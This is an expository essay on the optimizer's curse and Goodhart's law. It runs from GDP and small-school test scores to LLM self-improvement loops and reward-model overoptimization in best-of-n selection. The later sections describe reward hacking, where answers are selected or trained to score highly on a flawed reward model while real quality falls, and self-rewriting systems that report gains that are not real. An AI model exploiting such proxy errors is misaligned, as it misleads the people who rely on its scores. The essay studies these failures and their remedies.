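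This is a good answer for a government that pushes GDP to extremes, but it doesn't settle what happens when someone chooses among existing countries. There the direction of the error depends on how the gap varies with welfare. Without assuming independence, the slope of expected welfare on GDP is

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2Cov(V, X))

which is greater than 1 when Cov(V, X) is below −Var(X). The top scorer is then better than its score suggests. V′ meets this condition by construction. If X is independent of V, the gap for V′ is −X, and its covariance with V′ is −2Var(X). A real goal can meet it too, if the proxy omits enough of the things that make the best options good.

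### Is GDP's gap related to welfare?

Leisure is one such omission. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2018), in *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, found that adults work substantially longer hours in poor countries than in rich ones. This would be weaker evidence about welfare if people in rich countries worked less only because taxes discouraged them. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, the same economists compare the effects of taxes and income in a model and find that people in rich countries work less mainly because they value leisure more as their incomes rise. Health is another omission, since people in rich countries live longer. Both omissions make the gap lower where welfare is higher.

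Defensive spending may have the opposite effect. Nordhaus and Tobin estimated that it rose from 8% to 16% of American output between 1929 and 1965, so growth in total output overstated growth in the rest by nearly 10%. Unpaid care has the same effect if women elsewhere also move into paid work as their countries grow richer.

To see what each possibility does to the prediction, split the gap into a part that changes in step with welfare and a part e that is unrelated to it:

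X = kV + e, so U = (1 + k)V + e

Here U and V are the logarithms of GDP and welfare, measured from their averages. The table shows what to expect of a country whose GDP score is 2. It uses a variance of 1 for V and 0.04 for e, which gives a correlation of 0.98 when k is zero.

| What happens to the gap as welfare rises | k | Expected welfare | Expected gap | Correlation of GDP with welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
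| It falls (leisure and health) | −0.3 | 2.64 | −0.64 | 0.96 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.92 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| It rises (defensive spending) | 0.3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The expected gap changes a lot, and even changes sign, but the correlation hardly changes. As long as k is above −1, the part of the gap that depends on welfare stretches or compresses the scale without reordering the countries, and only e puts them in the wrong order. A gap that depends on welfare is therefore a serious problem for someone who wants to know how much better off the top country is, but a minor one for someone who only wants to pick it.

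The evidence favours the first row for comparisons between rich and poor countries. Jones and Klenow's estimate of the welfare developing countries lose through shorter lives is larger than the distortion from defensive spending in Nordhaus and Tobin's figures. Jones and Klenow also find that welfare differs more between countries than income does, but their measure does not deduct defensive spending, so it may exaggerate this pattern.

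If the pattern is real, someone who chooses a rich country to live in will be better off than its GDP suggests, so the error does them no harm. It does matter to someone deciding how much aid to send abroad, because it makes the poorest countries look better off than they are.

Among rich countries the relationship can reverse. For example, GDP exaggerates the United States' lead over France. One pair of countries can't establish a rule, but it is a good reason not to apply a correction estimated from the whole world to the few richest countries.

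## Picking the best scorer on a small test: schools and self-improving AI

Economists can't measure a country's true welfare directly, so they can only estimate how far GDP departs from it. Test scores are easier to check. If a school or an AI system does well on a small test, a larger one will show how much of the result was luck. In both cases, most of the gap between the two scores is sampling noise, the error that comes from testing only a few pupils or asking only a few questions.

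### Small schools at both ends of the table

An average over a few pupils varies more than an average over many. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average over n unrelated pupils has a standard deviation of

σ/√n

The mathematician Abraham de Moivre published this result in 1730. In *The Most Dangerous Equation* (2007), the statistician Howard Wainer calls it uniquely dangerous because of what people have done in ignorance of it. For example, the American counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural, but so are the counties with the highest rates, which are often next door, so the low rates don't show that country life is healthy. A single death is enough to move a county of 100 people from one end of the ranking to the other.

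Wainer and Harris Zwerling found the same pattern among 1,662 Pennsylvania schools with fifth-grade test scores. If size had nothing to do with scores, one or two of the 50 smallest schools should have been in the top 50. Six were, but nine were in the bottom 50, and across all the schools there was almost no relationship between enrolment and average score. Someone who looked only at the top 50 would miss this and might conclude that small schools teach better.

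Suppose that pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, and that schools' true averages (what they would score over many years with similar pupils) have a standard deviation of 20. The noise in a school's average score then has a standard deviation of 20 points if it tests 25 pupils and 5 points if it tests 400. The small school has a 3.9% chance of scoring at least 50 points above average, compared with 0.8% for the large one, and each is equally likely to score at least 50 points below average. Small schools are therefore about five times as likely to appear at either extreme, even though they are no better or worse on average.

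Pennsylvania's figures allow a rough estimate of the noise in its smallest schools' average scores. Of these schools, 12% were in the top 3% of the table and 18% were in the bottom 3%, so if the scores were roughly normal, their averages spread nearly twice as widely as other schools' averages. If the true differences between small schools are as large as those between big ones, noise made up at least about 70% of the variance among the smallest schools. But small schools may really differ more, for instance because each serves a single neighbourhood. Several years of scores would help to settle this, because a real advantage mostly persists while luck changes with each year's pupils.

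### The campaign to create small schools

In the late 1990s the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation began supporting small schools across the United States. According to Wainer, it had given about $1.7 billion to education projects by 2001, and other foundations and the federal Department of Education later joined it in backing smaller schools. New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Seattle had programmes to split large schools. One argument for splitting them was that small schools were overrepresented among the best performers.

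Mountlake Terrace High School, near Seattle, split its 1,800 pupils into five schools with the help of a grant of almost $1 million. Class sizes stayed the same, but each new school had fewer teachers, and pupils complained that some teachers didn't really know the subjects they taught. In Pennsylvania's eleventh grade, pupils at larger schools did better on average, which Wainer attributes to a wider choice of courses and more specialised teachers. In October 2005 the foundation announced it was moving away from splitting high schools, because it now thought better classroom teaching and work with whole districts should come first.

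Wainer blames the spending on ignorance of de Moivre's equation. That is probably too simple, since supporters of small schools made many other claims for them, and he examined only test results. A flat line across existing schools also doesn't show the effect of splitting a particular school. But splitting does make the averages noisier. If a school is split into five equal parts, each part's average has √5, or about 2.2, times as much noise as the original school's. A state that split many of its schools would therefore have more small schools at both the top and the bottom of its table, even if no pupil learned anything extra.

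### Discounting each score by its own noise

The advice to take the top scorer and expect less of it assumed that every score was equally noisy. When some are noisier than others, each needs its own discount. Smith and Winkler, who named the optimizer's curse, recommended this in 2006. The chooser starts with a prior, meaning an expectation about the true values before seeing any scores, and then moves towards each score by an amount that depends on its noise. If everything is normally distributed, the adjusted estimate for option i is

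average + (score of i − average) · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(Xᵢ))

where Var(Xᵢ) is the variance of the noise in that option's score. The chooser then ranks the options by their adjusted estimates. The following table applies this to two schools from the invented example:

| | Pupils tested | Points above average | Noise variance | Share of the score to believe | Expected true points above average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
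| Small school | 25 | 60 | 400 | 0.50 | 30 |
| Large school | 400 | 40 | 25 | 0.94 | 38 |

The small school has the higher score, but there is a 70% chance that the large one is better. The small school would have to score 75 points above average to have an even chance of being better. So choosing the top scorer is a good rule only if the scores are about equally reliable.

Without such an adjustment, accuracy can be a handicap. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) describes ten bidders competing for an item that is worth the same to all of them. One bidder knows its exact value. If everyone bids their estimate, that bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

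*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives short proofs that the adjustment removes the average disappointment and improves the choices. An adjusted estimate is the average true value of options with those scores, so the highest one is not too high on average. The choices improve because no other rule using the same scores can pick an option with a higher expected value.

The adjustment matters even when the options are quite different from one another. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three alternatives whose true values were equally spaced, with estimation errors that had a standard deviation of 1. When the spacing is also 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, according to their 2007 *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*. Their original paper, published a year earlier, suggested that the adjustment didn't matter in such cases because a mistake in the simulation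 had put the figure at 0.22. With a spacing of 2, the chooser picks the best alternative 92% of the time but should still expect to be disappointed by 0.21, because even the best alternative is more likely to win when its estimate happens to be too high.

### Where the prior comes from

Both proofs assume the chooser's prior is correct. Someone who thinks schools differ more than they do will discount high scores too little and still be disappointed. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, accepts that Smith and Winkler's method removes the curse, but asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from.

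The scores themselves can provide part of the answer. A reader's comment on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One has an exact label of 50. For each of the other nine, the commenter made a noisy label by taking the true number of coins, adding the roll of one 20-sided die and subtracting the roll of another. These labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 looks best, but each of the nine contains 45 coins.

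A chooser who knew only the labels and the dice could have avoided this mistake. The nine labels average 48.6, with a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes. The chooser should therefore count about 7% of a label's difference from the average as real. That lowers the estimate for the box labelled 60 to 49.4, slightly worse than the exact 50. Nine labels give only a rough idea of the spread, but nearly all the variation among them could be noise.

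Statisticians use the term "hierarchical" for methods that estimate the prior from the whole group of options. Gelman mentions in *The optimizer's curse* that he and two colleagues published a hierarchical remedy in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler.

The distributions don't have to be normal either. In *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, Vaeth (2025) proves that a less precise score should always leave the chooser's estimate closer to the prior average, as long as the prior is symmetric and log-concave (which rules out heavy tails) and the errors are symmetric with a single peak. The theorem doesn't cover an error that is always plus or minus 10, like the one in *Embedded Agency*, because it has two peaks.

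### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Some AI systems improve themselves by proposing a change, trying it on a small test, and keeping it if the score goes up. Litao Hu of Meta and Yutong Tang of Microsoft measured how well this works in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (October 2026).

Hu and Tang used small versions of Qwen, a family of open language models. Each run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model received its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. A program scored these on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 test questions. The best version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher by any amount, a rule known as greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang then measured accuracy on 600 held-out questions, which the program never used for choosing. With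 600 questions, a comparison between two instructions is still uncertain by 1.5 to 2 points, but that is small compared with the noise in a 16-question test.

With 16 questions, each answer counts for 6.25 percentage points. Rewriting an instruction changes many answers at once, so the noise in a comparison had a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 11 points. Sixteen times as many questions cut the noise to a quarter, as sixteen times as many pupils do for a school.

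The main experiment ran each setting eight times, with the hypotheses fixed in advance. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, and solving school maths problems. The table gives the average results after 20 rounds, in percentage points. The overstatement is the final score on the test used for choosing, minus held-out accuracy.

| Task and model size (parameters) | Real gain, 16 questions | Overstatement, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Overstatement, 256 questions |
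| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question types, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Question types, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Bank messages, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Maths problems, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The overstatement was 13 to 20 points with the 16-question test and 1 to 5 points with the 256-question test. On the question-type task, the larger test also led to better instructions. On the other two tasks, there was little real improvement to find with either test. On the bank-message task, runs with the 16-question test recorded an average gain of 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy barely changed.

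Good rewrites were rare after the first round. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every proposal on the held-out questions. On question types, the starting instruction was just "Classify the question," which was easy to improve, and 75% to 100% of the first rewrites helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting. Later proposals lowered the score by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points.

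The problem was starker with a newer model that started from a competent instruction. Over eight runs with 16 questions, its measured gains averaged 14.8 points on question types and 11.7 on bank messages. The real changes were −1.5 and +0.2 points, neither clearly different from zero. With 256 questions, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

A larger test isn't always the best use of a fixed budget, though. Hu and Tang also examined GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions. With 16 questions, the gain on question types was 38.8 points by the scores GEPA used for choosing, about twice the real gain of 19.2. With 256 questions, the measured gain was much closer to the real one, but the real gain was no larger. Testing each candidate used more of the budget, so GEPA could try far fewer of them.

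### How every step can report a gain while accuracy falls

Greedy acceptance can make a system steadily worse. Suppose that every rewrite lowers true accuracy by 2 points, that the system tests one rewrite per round on fresh questions, and that the noise in the measured change has a standard deviation of 8 points. Luck adds more than 2 points 40% of the time, so the system accepts 40% of the rewrites, with an average measured gain of 5.7 points each. After 20 rounds it has accepted about eight. The measured gains add up to about 46 points, but true accuracy has fallen by about 16.

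Testing more rewrites per round speeds up the decline. With four candidates whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks like an improvement rises from 40% to 87%. In the earlier example of a hundred options, a larger pool led to a better choice because the options differed in actual quality and the chooser had to pick one. Here all the rewrites are equally bad, and the system would do better to keep what it has.

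Hu and Tang show that the remedy in theory is again shrinkage. If rewrites have an average effect of μ with a standard deviation of s, and the test adds independent noise with a standard deviation of e, the adjusted estimate is positive only when the measured gain exceeds

−μ · e²/s²

In a pilot with the smaller model on question types, later rewrites had an average effect of about −9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the noise is 8 points, the system should accept a rewrite only if it scores at least 12 points higher, which is about two more right answers out of 16. With 256 questions, the noise falls to 2 points and the threshold to 0.7 points, which is still about two more right answers.

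The decline is certain in the simplified model, but the experiments give it only weak support. In early runs on bank messages with 16 questions, accuracy fell by 5.4 points, but there were only three runs. In the main experiment it fell by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Reusing the same questions may explain why real systems hold up better. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score on those questions, and later rewrites have to beat that score. This keeps out more bad rewrites, though it may also keep out some good ones. In one small comparison on question types, drawing new questions every round doubled the number of accepted rewrites, and the final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the questions were reused.

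### Fresh questions and stricter rules

The most reliable remedy was to test the starting instruction and the current one on questions that hadn't been used for choosing. Luck on the first set of questions doesn't carry over to the second, so the selection doesn't bias the new score. In the runs that used 16 questions for choosing, testing on 64 fresh questions cut the average error in the reported gain from 10.8 points to zero. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number the system used for choosing.

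With the check, single estimates were still off by about 6 points, compared with 15.5 without it. The average real gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so one estimate isn't enough to tell whether a particular run made progress. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred fresh questions.

Shrinking each reported gain, using only the scores the system already had, also removed most of the average error, but average errors of up to 8.5 points remained in individual settings. All the rewrites in a round are compared with the same current instruction, so any chance error in that instruction's score shifts every measured gain equally and can't be detected by comparing the rewrites.

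Neither correction changes which instruction the system ends up with. For that, Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite. In isolated decisions with 16 fresh questions, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while a rule based on shrinkage raised it by 0.28. Over whole runs on a reused test, the advantage disappeared:

- The shrinkage rule, with its prior taken from a pilot, ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above.
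- Choosing on half the questions and requiring the winner to succeed on the other half ended 1.6 points below. The difference could be chance.
- A conventional significance test at the 5% level gave up 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain on question types for the smaller and larger models. With only 16 questions it accepted almost nothing, including the first rewrites that would have helped.

The rules may have added little because reusing a test already discourages later changes. But these were small models editing short instructions, and stricter rules might help more where a bad change does lasting damage. Developers can still use fresh questions to estimate how much of the measured progress is real, as long as they don't use the results to pick the best of several runs. That would make the fresh questions part of the selection, and the bias would return.

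### When separate data is not enough

Held-out questions work because someone can run the chosen instruction on them and see whether the answers are right. Many decisions can't be checked this way. A government that assigns refugees to cities sees whether each person finds work in their assigned city, but not whether they would have found work elsewhere. Researchers often estimate the missing outcomes with a statistical model, and some train one model to choose the assignments and another, on separate data, to evaluate them.

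*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this precaution can fail completely. Two models trained on different people have different random errors, but they can share systematic ones. Suppose a city's advantage grows with a refugee's schooling up to ten years and then levels off. A straight-line model fitted mostly to people with little schooling will overestimate the advantage for university graduates. The chooser sends graduates there, and a second straight-line model trained on other people confirms the same imaginary benefit. More data wouldn't help, because the error comes from assuming a straight line.

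More flexible models can avoid that mistake but have a related one. To keep them from fitting noise, their designers shrink uncertain predictions towards a default value. If very few people of some type have gone to a city where they do badly, the model may pull its prediction for them up towards the average and make the city look better than it is. A second model with the same default will tend to make the same error. Shrinkage removes the curse only when the prior suits the cases it is applied to, and a carelessly chosen default may not.

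Bastani and colleagues tested the method on simulated refugees for whom no assignment could do better than a random one. The method still estimated gains in employment of around 60%. Published studies of real refugees had estimated gains of 22% to 75%, so the method could have produced estimates of that size even if there were no real gains. The method is also common. All but two of 55 papers on data-driven decisions from a leading management journal relied on a model to estimate the benefit.

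Separate data is enough when the estimates are unbiased, as when a company randomly assigns customers to two versions of a website and compares the averages. Where the original assignments were random, researchers can also avoid using a model. They look only at people who received the assignment the new policy would have given them, and weight each person by how unlikely that assignment was. The results can be very noisy if there are many possible assignments, but the choice of policy doesn't bias them if it was made using other data. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the refugee research teams produced estimates that don't depend on a model, and these established a real gain.

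## Picking the best of many AI answers by a learned score

Hu and Tang's systems chose instructions by counting right answers. Many requests to a language model, such as a request for a letter of condolence, have no answer key. For these, developers use a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It learns this from pairs of answers that people have compared.

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to the same request and a program keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The score is a proxy for the answer's real quality, which is the goal. A longer test averages away sampling noise, but rescoring an answer doesn't reduce a reward model's error, because the model gives the same answer the same score every time. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, increasing n would still always improve the winner's average quality,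 but with real reward models it may not.

### An artificial judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n, the number of answers to choose from, grows. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. A language model then wrote up to 60,000 answers to a question, and the gold model scored the one that the proxy rated highest.

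As n grew, the winner's proxy score kept rising, but on average its gold score rose and then fell. The gold scores fitted the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the improvement in gold score over a single random answer. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model usually writes. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The improvement starts at a rate of α per unit of distance, β sets how fast it wears off, and the peak comes at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

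| Answers (n) | Distance (d) | Improvement in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This extrapolation is smaller than the increase in n suggests, since d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores and a weaker decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

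Individual questions follow the curve less closely. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

Independent normal noise can't explain the average decline, because it makes expected quality rise more slowly with the score but never fall. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that expected quality never falls as the score rises if the errors are independent of quality and the logarithm of their density is concave. This holds for any distribution of quality, and both normal and exponential errors meet the density condition. A decline therefore requires errors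 of another shape, such as heavy-tailed ones, or errors that depend on quality.

Gao and colleagues think the decline is mostly extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when they are already too long. Their experiment may understate the problem, because it covers only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model. It leaves out the mistakes of people who compare real answers, who can choose ones that merely look right.

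### How heavy tails take over the winner's score

Suppose quality and error both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an answer scores 10. If both are normal, the density of quality v together with error x is proportional to

exp(−v²/2 − x²/2)

Quality 5 points above average with an error of 5 has a relative likelihood of exp(−25), while average quality with an error of 10 has a relative likelihood of exp(−50). The first combination is about 70 billion times as likely, so a score of 10 most likely comes from both quality and error.

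Now give the error a heavy-tailed density proportional to exp(−3.31√|x|), where the 3.31 keeps the variance at 1. An error of 10 is then only about 20 times rarer than an error of 5. Quality is still normal, so a quality of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than average quality. Average quality with an error of 10 is now more than 10,000 times as likely as the even split, and the error takes nearly all of the score. The expected quality at different scores is:

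| Score | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.2 |

At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed error does less damage than the normal one, because most heavy-tailed errors are small. It does far more damage at high scores, where selecting harder lowers the expected quality of the chosen answer.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens for a wide class of errors. Let quality V and error X be independent, and suppose that:

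- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) tends to 2 for two independent draws of X. A very large sum is then nearly always due to one large draw.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1.

Then, as the threshold t rises,

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

In the limit, the selected answers are no better than answers picked at random. Kwa and colleagues also prove that expected quality instead grows without limit if quality has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, as it does for a normal error.

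If the score's error is independent of an answer's quality, selection can't do worse on average than a random pick. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an appendix to an earlier account of the theorem, gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, an answer passes the threshold t if its quality is at least t − x, and learning that a quantity is at least some level never lowers its expected value. This is true for every x, so it is also true when averaged over all errors.

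Some readers therefore object to the word "catastrophic", since the chooser only ends up back at the start. Defenders reply that it echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing an old skill while learning a new one. They add that returning to the starting model is bad if that model isn't safe to use. This is a fair point about the starting model, but the theorem shows only that the effort of choosing is wasted, not that it does harm.

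A high correlation between proxy and goal protects only weakly against heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) suggest in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when errors follow a power law, selecting a fraction of the options smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, can be counterproductive. For the correlation of 0.98 between GDP and Jones and Klenow's welfare measure, that fraction is about a fifth. Nobody has shown that GDP's errors follow a power law, though extreme errors do occur, as in Ireland's 2015 figure.

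### Errors that depend on quality

The theorems about heavy tails are seriously limited because a reward model's errors are probably not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues reached this view after scoring 30,000 random strings of text with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 texts from a language model with one of them. The scores looked roughly normal, except that one model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Independent errors with light tails shouldn't produce the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, so dependence is the likelier explanation, though the reward models in that experiment may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

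When errors depend on quality, selection can lose its benefit even if the errors are normal and unbiased. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a variance of 1. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers have no error. A very high score then almost always belongs to a middling answer with a large error. As the score rises, expected quality tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better middling answers need a smaller error to reach the same score. This is still worse than if every answer had errors with a variance of 4, since expected quality would then grow without limit. Making the scores of the best answers more accurate has therefore made selection worse.

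Picking the highest-scoring answer can also do worse than picking at random, because higher scores can go with worse answers. Suppose the score's error is zero for answers of above-average quality, and plus or minus v² with equal probability for answers whose quality v is below average. The score is unbiased at every level of quality. Yet an answer that scores 10 almost certainly has a quality of about −3.7, because −3.7 + 3.7² is about 10, and a quality of −3.7 is far more common than a quality of 10.

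In this example the worst answers have the largest errors, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that errors can do unlimited damage even when their variance is the same at every level of quality, if the thickness of their tails differs. If the tails are thickest for the worst options, a high enough score points to an extremely bad one.

Dependence between the goal and the error isn't always harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) consider the case where the two are jointly normal and correlated. If the goal varies more than the error, harder selection keeps raising the goal, whatever the correlation. They also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors go with low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to zero, its lowest possible value.

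In that example, the shape of the error's tail makes little difference to best-of-n. With a lighter tail, the expected goal value falls faster as the score cutoff rises, but fewer options pass the cutoff. If the error density falls as 1/x³, one option in 10,000 scores above 100, and those options have an expected goal value of about 0.0001, compared with an average of 1 for all options. If the density falls as 1/x⁴, only one option in a million scores above 100, and the expected goal value is about 0.000001. When the same fraction of options is kept, the expected goal value is equally low in both cases.

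Even when the errors are normal, best-of-n can do worse than a random pick if bad answers have noisier scores. Gui and colleagues prove that when the errors are normal and their spread depends on quality, the winner's expected quality tends to the quality level with the noisiest scores as n grows. Suppose half of all answers are good and half are bad. Good answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and bad answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2.

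| Score | Chance that the answer is good |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 6 | 0.07% |

Among 1,000 answers, the highest-scoring good answer has an average score of about 4.0, and the highest-scoring bad answer about 6.1. In a simulation where the noise was largest for the worst answers, Gui and colleagues found that picking the highest-scoring of 512 answers could do worse than picking one at random. One simulated scorer ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, but the answers it picked still got worse when it chose from more than 32.

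### How often real reward models fail

Late downturns were rare when Gui and colleagues tested real reward models. A language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems and 1,319 school maths problems, and four reward models scored them. When the question and answer were in their usual format, chance could explain any decline in all eight pairings of reward model and problem set.

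One reward model did fail when it received only the answers to the competition problems. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 to 8.8 points. The decline nearly vanished when a placeholder replaced the missing question, so the question's absence wasn't the whole reason. In the failing format, the answer also appeared where the user's message normally goes, which may have distorted the scores.

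The researchers then turned to public data with 32 answers to each prompt. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task: two sets of exam questions, maths problems, instruction-following and coding. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scoring answers were correct more often than average. The six exceptions were all in coding:

| Reward model | Pairs in the right order | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (points) |
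| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |

Only Eurus showed a clear rise followed by a fall. The last four ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so even choosing between two answers did harm. Wrong programs ranked near the top were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include documentation, so polish may have raised their scores.

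These results don't contradict the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Their proxies were often much smaller than modern reward models, and they searched up to 60,000 answers instead of 32 or 256. The answers in the public data also came from models released in 2024. Gui and colleagues prove that testing with a given number of answers can't rule out a decline with more answers, because the failure may occur at scores so high that smaller samples rarely reach them.

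### Stopping early and scoring cautiously

The simplest remedy is to choose from fewer answers, which means using a smaller n. Standard tests of reward models average over all answers, but with 64 answers the winner comes from the highest-scoring 1% about half the time. Gui and colleagues therefore split the prompts into halves and checked the four highest-scoring of 32 answers on one half. If those were correct less often than average, they capped n at the value that worked best on that half. They measured the result on the other half, for the same reason that Hu and Tang used fresh questions.

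Compared with always using n = 32, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six failing combinations and by 0.85 points across all 65. Nearly all of the overall gain came from those six. A softer rule, which picks answers at random but favours those with higher scores, did about as well. The share of pairs in the right order was almost as accurate as the check of the top scores at predicting where a cap would help. Both measures need prompts with known correct answers, which limits their use for tasks without them, such as writing a letter of condolence.

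Pessimistic scoring is a more cautious method that lowers an answer's score when the score is uncertain. If the penalty is twice the uncertainty, an answer that scores 6 with an uncertainty of 2 counts as 2, and loses to an answer that scores 4 with an uncertainty of 0.5, which counts as 3. Developers can estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree, but this won't catch mistakes that all the models share, like the imaginary benefit of sending graduates to the wrong city. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n to reduce reward hacking, in which pursuing a higher score makes the real result worse. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates reward hacking but may be too conservative in practice.

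Limiting the scores themselves can work too. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tests this on ARGS, a method that uses a reward model to steer an answer while the language model is writing it. When the steering was strong and the scores had no limit, the average score rose, but the answers won or tied less than 40% of the time when GPT-4 judged them. A tight limit prevented this. In best-of-n, a limit on the final scores creates ties among all answers above it, so the scores can't be used to choose between them. Kwa and colleagues warn that limits can also discard real information, such as the size of a trading system's largest gains and losses.

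### Limits on distance from the starting model

Developers also use reward models to train language models, raising the probability of answers that score well. They usually subtract a KL divergence penalty from the score to keep the trained model close to the starting one. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like stopping the training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model.

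Heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty completely ineffective, as Kwa and colleagues prove. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds x is 1/x³. Training might make errors above 1,000 appear once in 1,000 answers instead of once in a billion. This raises the average score by more than a point, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. Making errors above a million appear once in a million answers raises the score by the same amount with an even smaller divergence. The penalty is then almost zero, and the quality of the answers hardly changes.

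Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a penalty based on chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model makes each of its answers, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus 1. An answer that has become 1,000 times likelier therefore counts as 6.9 in KL divergence and 999 in chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000 for errors above 1,000 and about a million for errors above a million, so the penalty for the trick increases as the errors grow.

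Their main theorem needs no assumption that errors are independent or light-tailed. It requires only a positive correlation r between the proxy and the goal among the starting model's answers. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The proxy is then r times the goal plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has no correlation with the goal. Moving to a new model can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Hence

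gain in goal ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) · √χ²)/r

The theorem also applies to best-of-n, for which χ² works out as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy scores are normal, the guaranteed gains in quality, in standard deviations, are:

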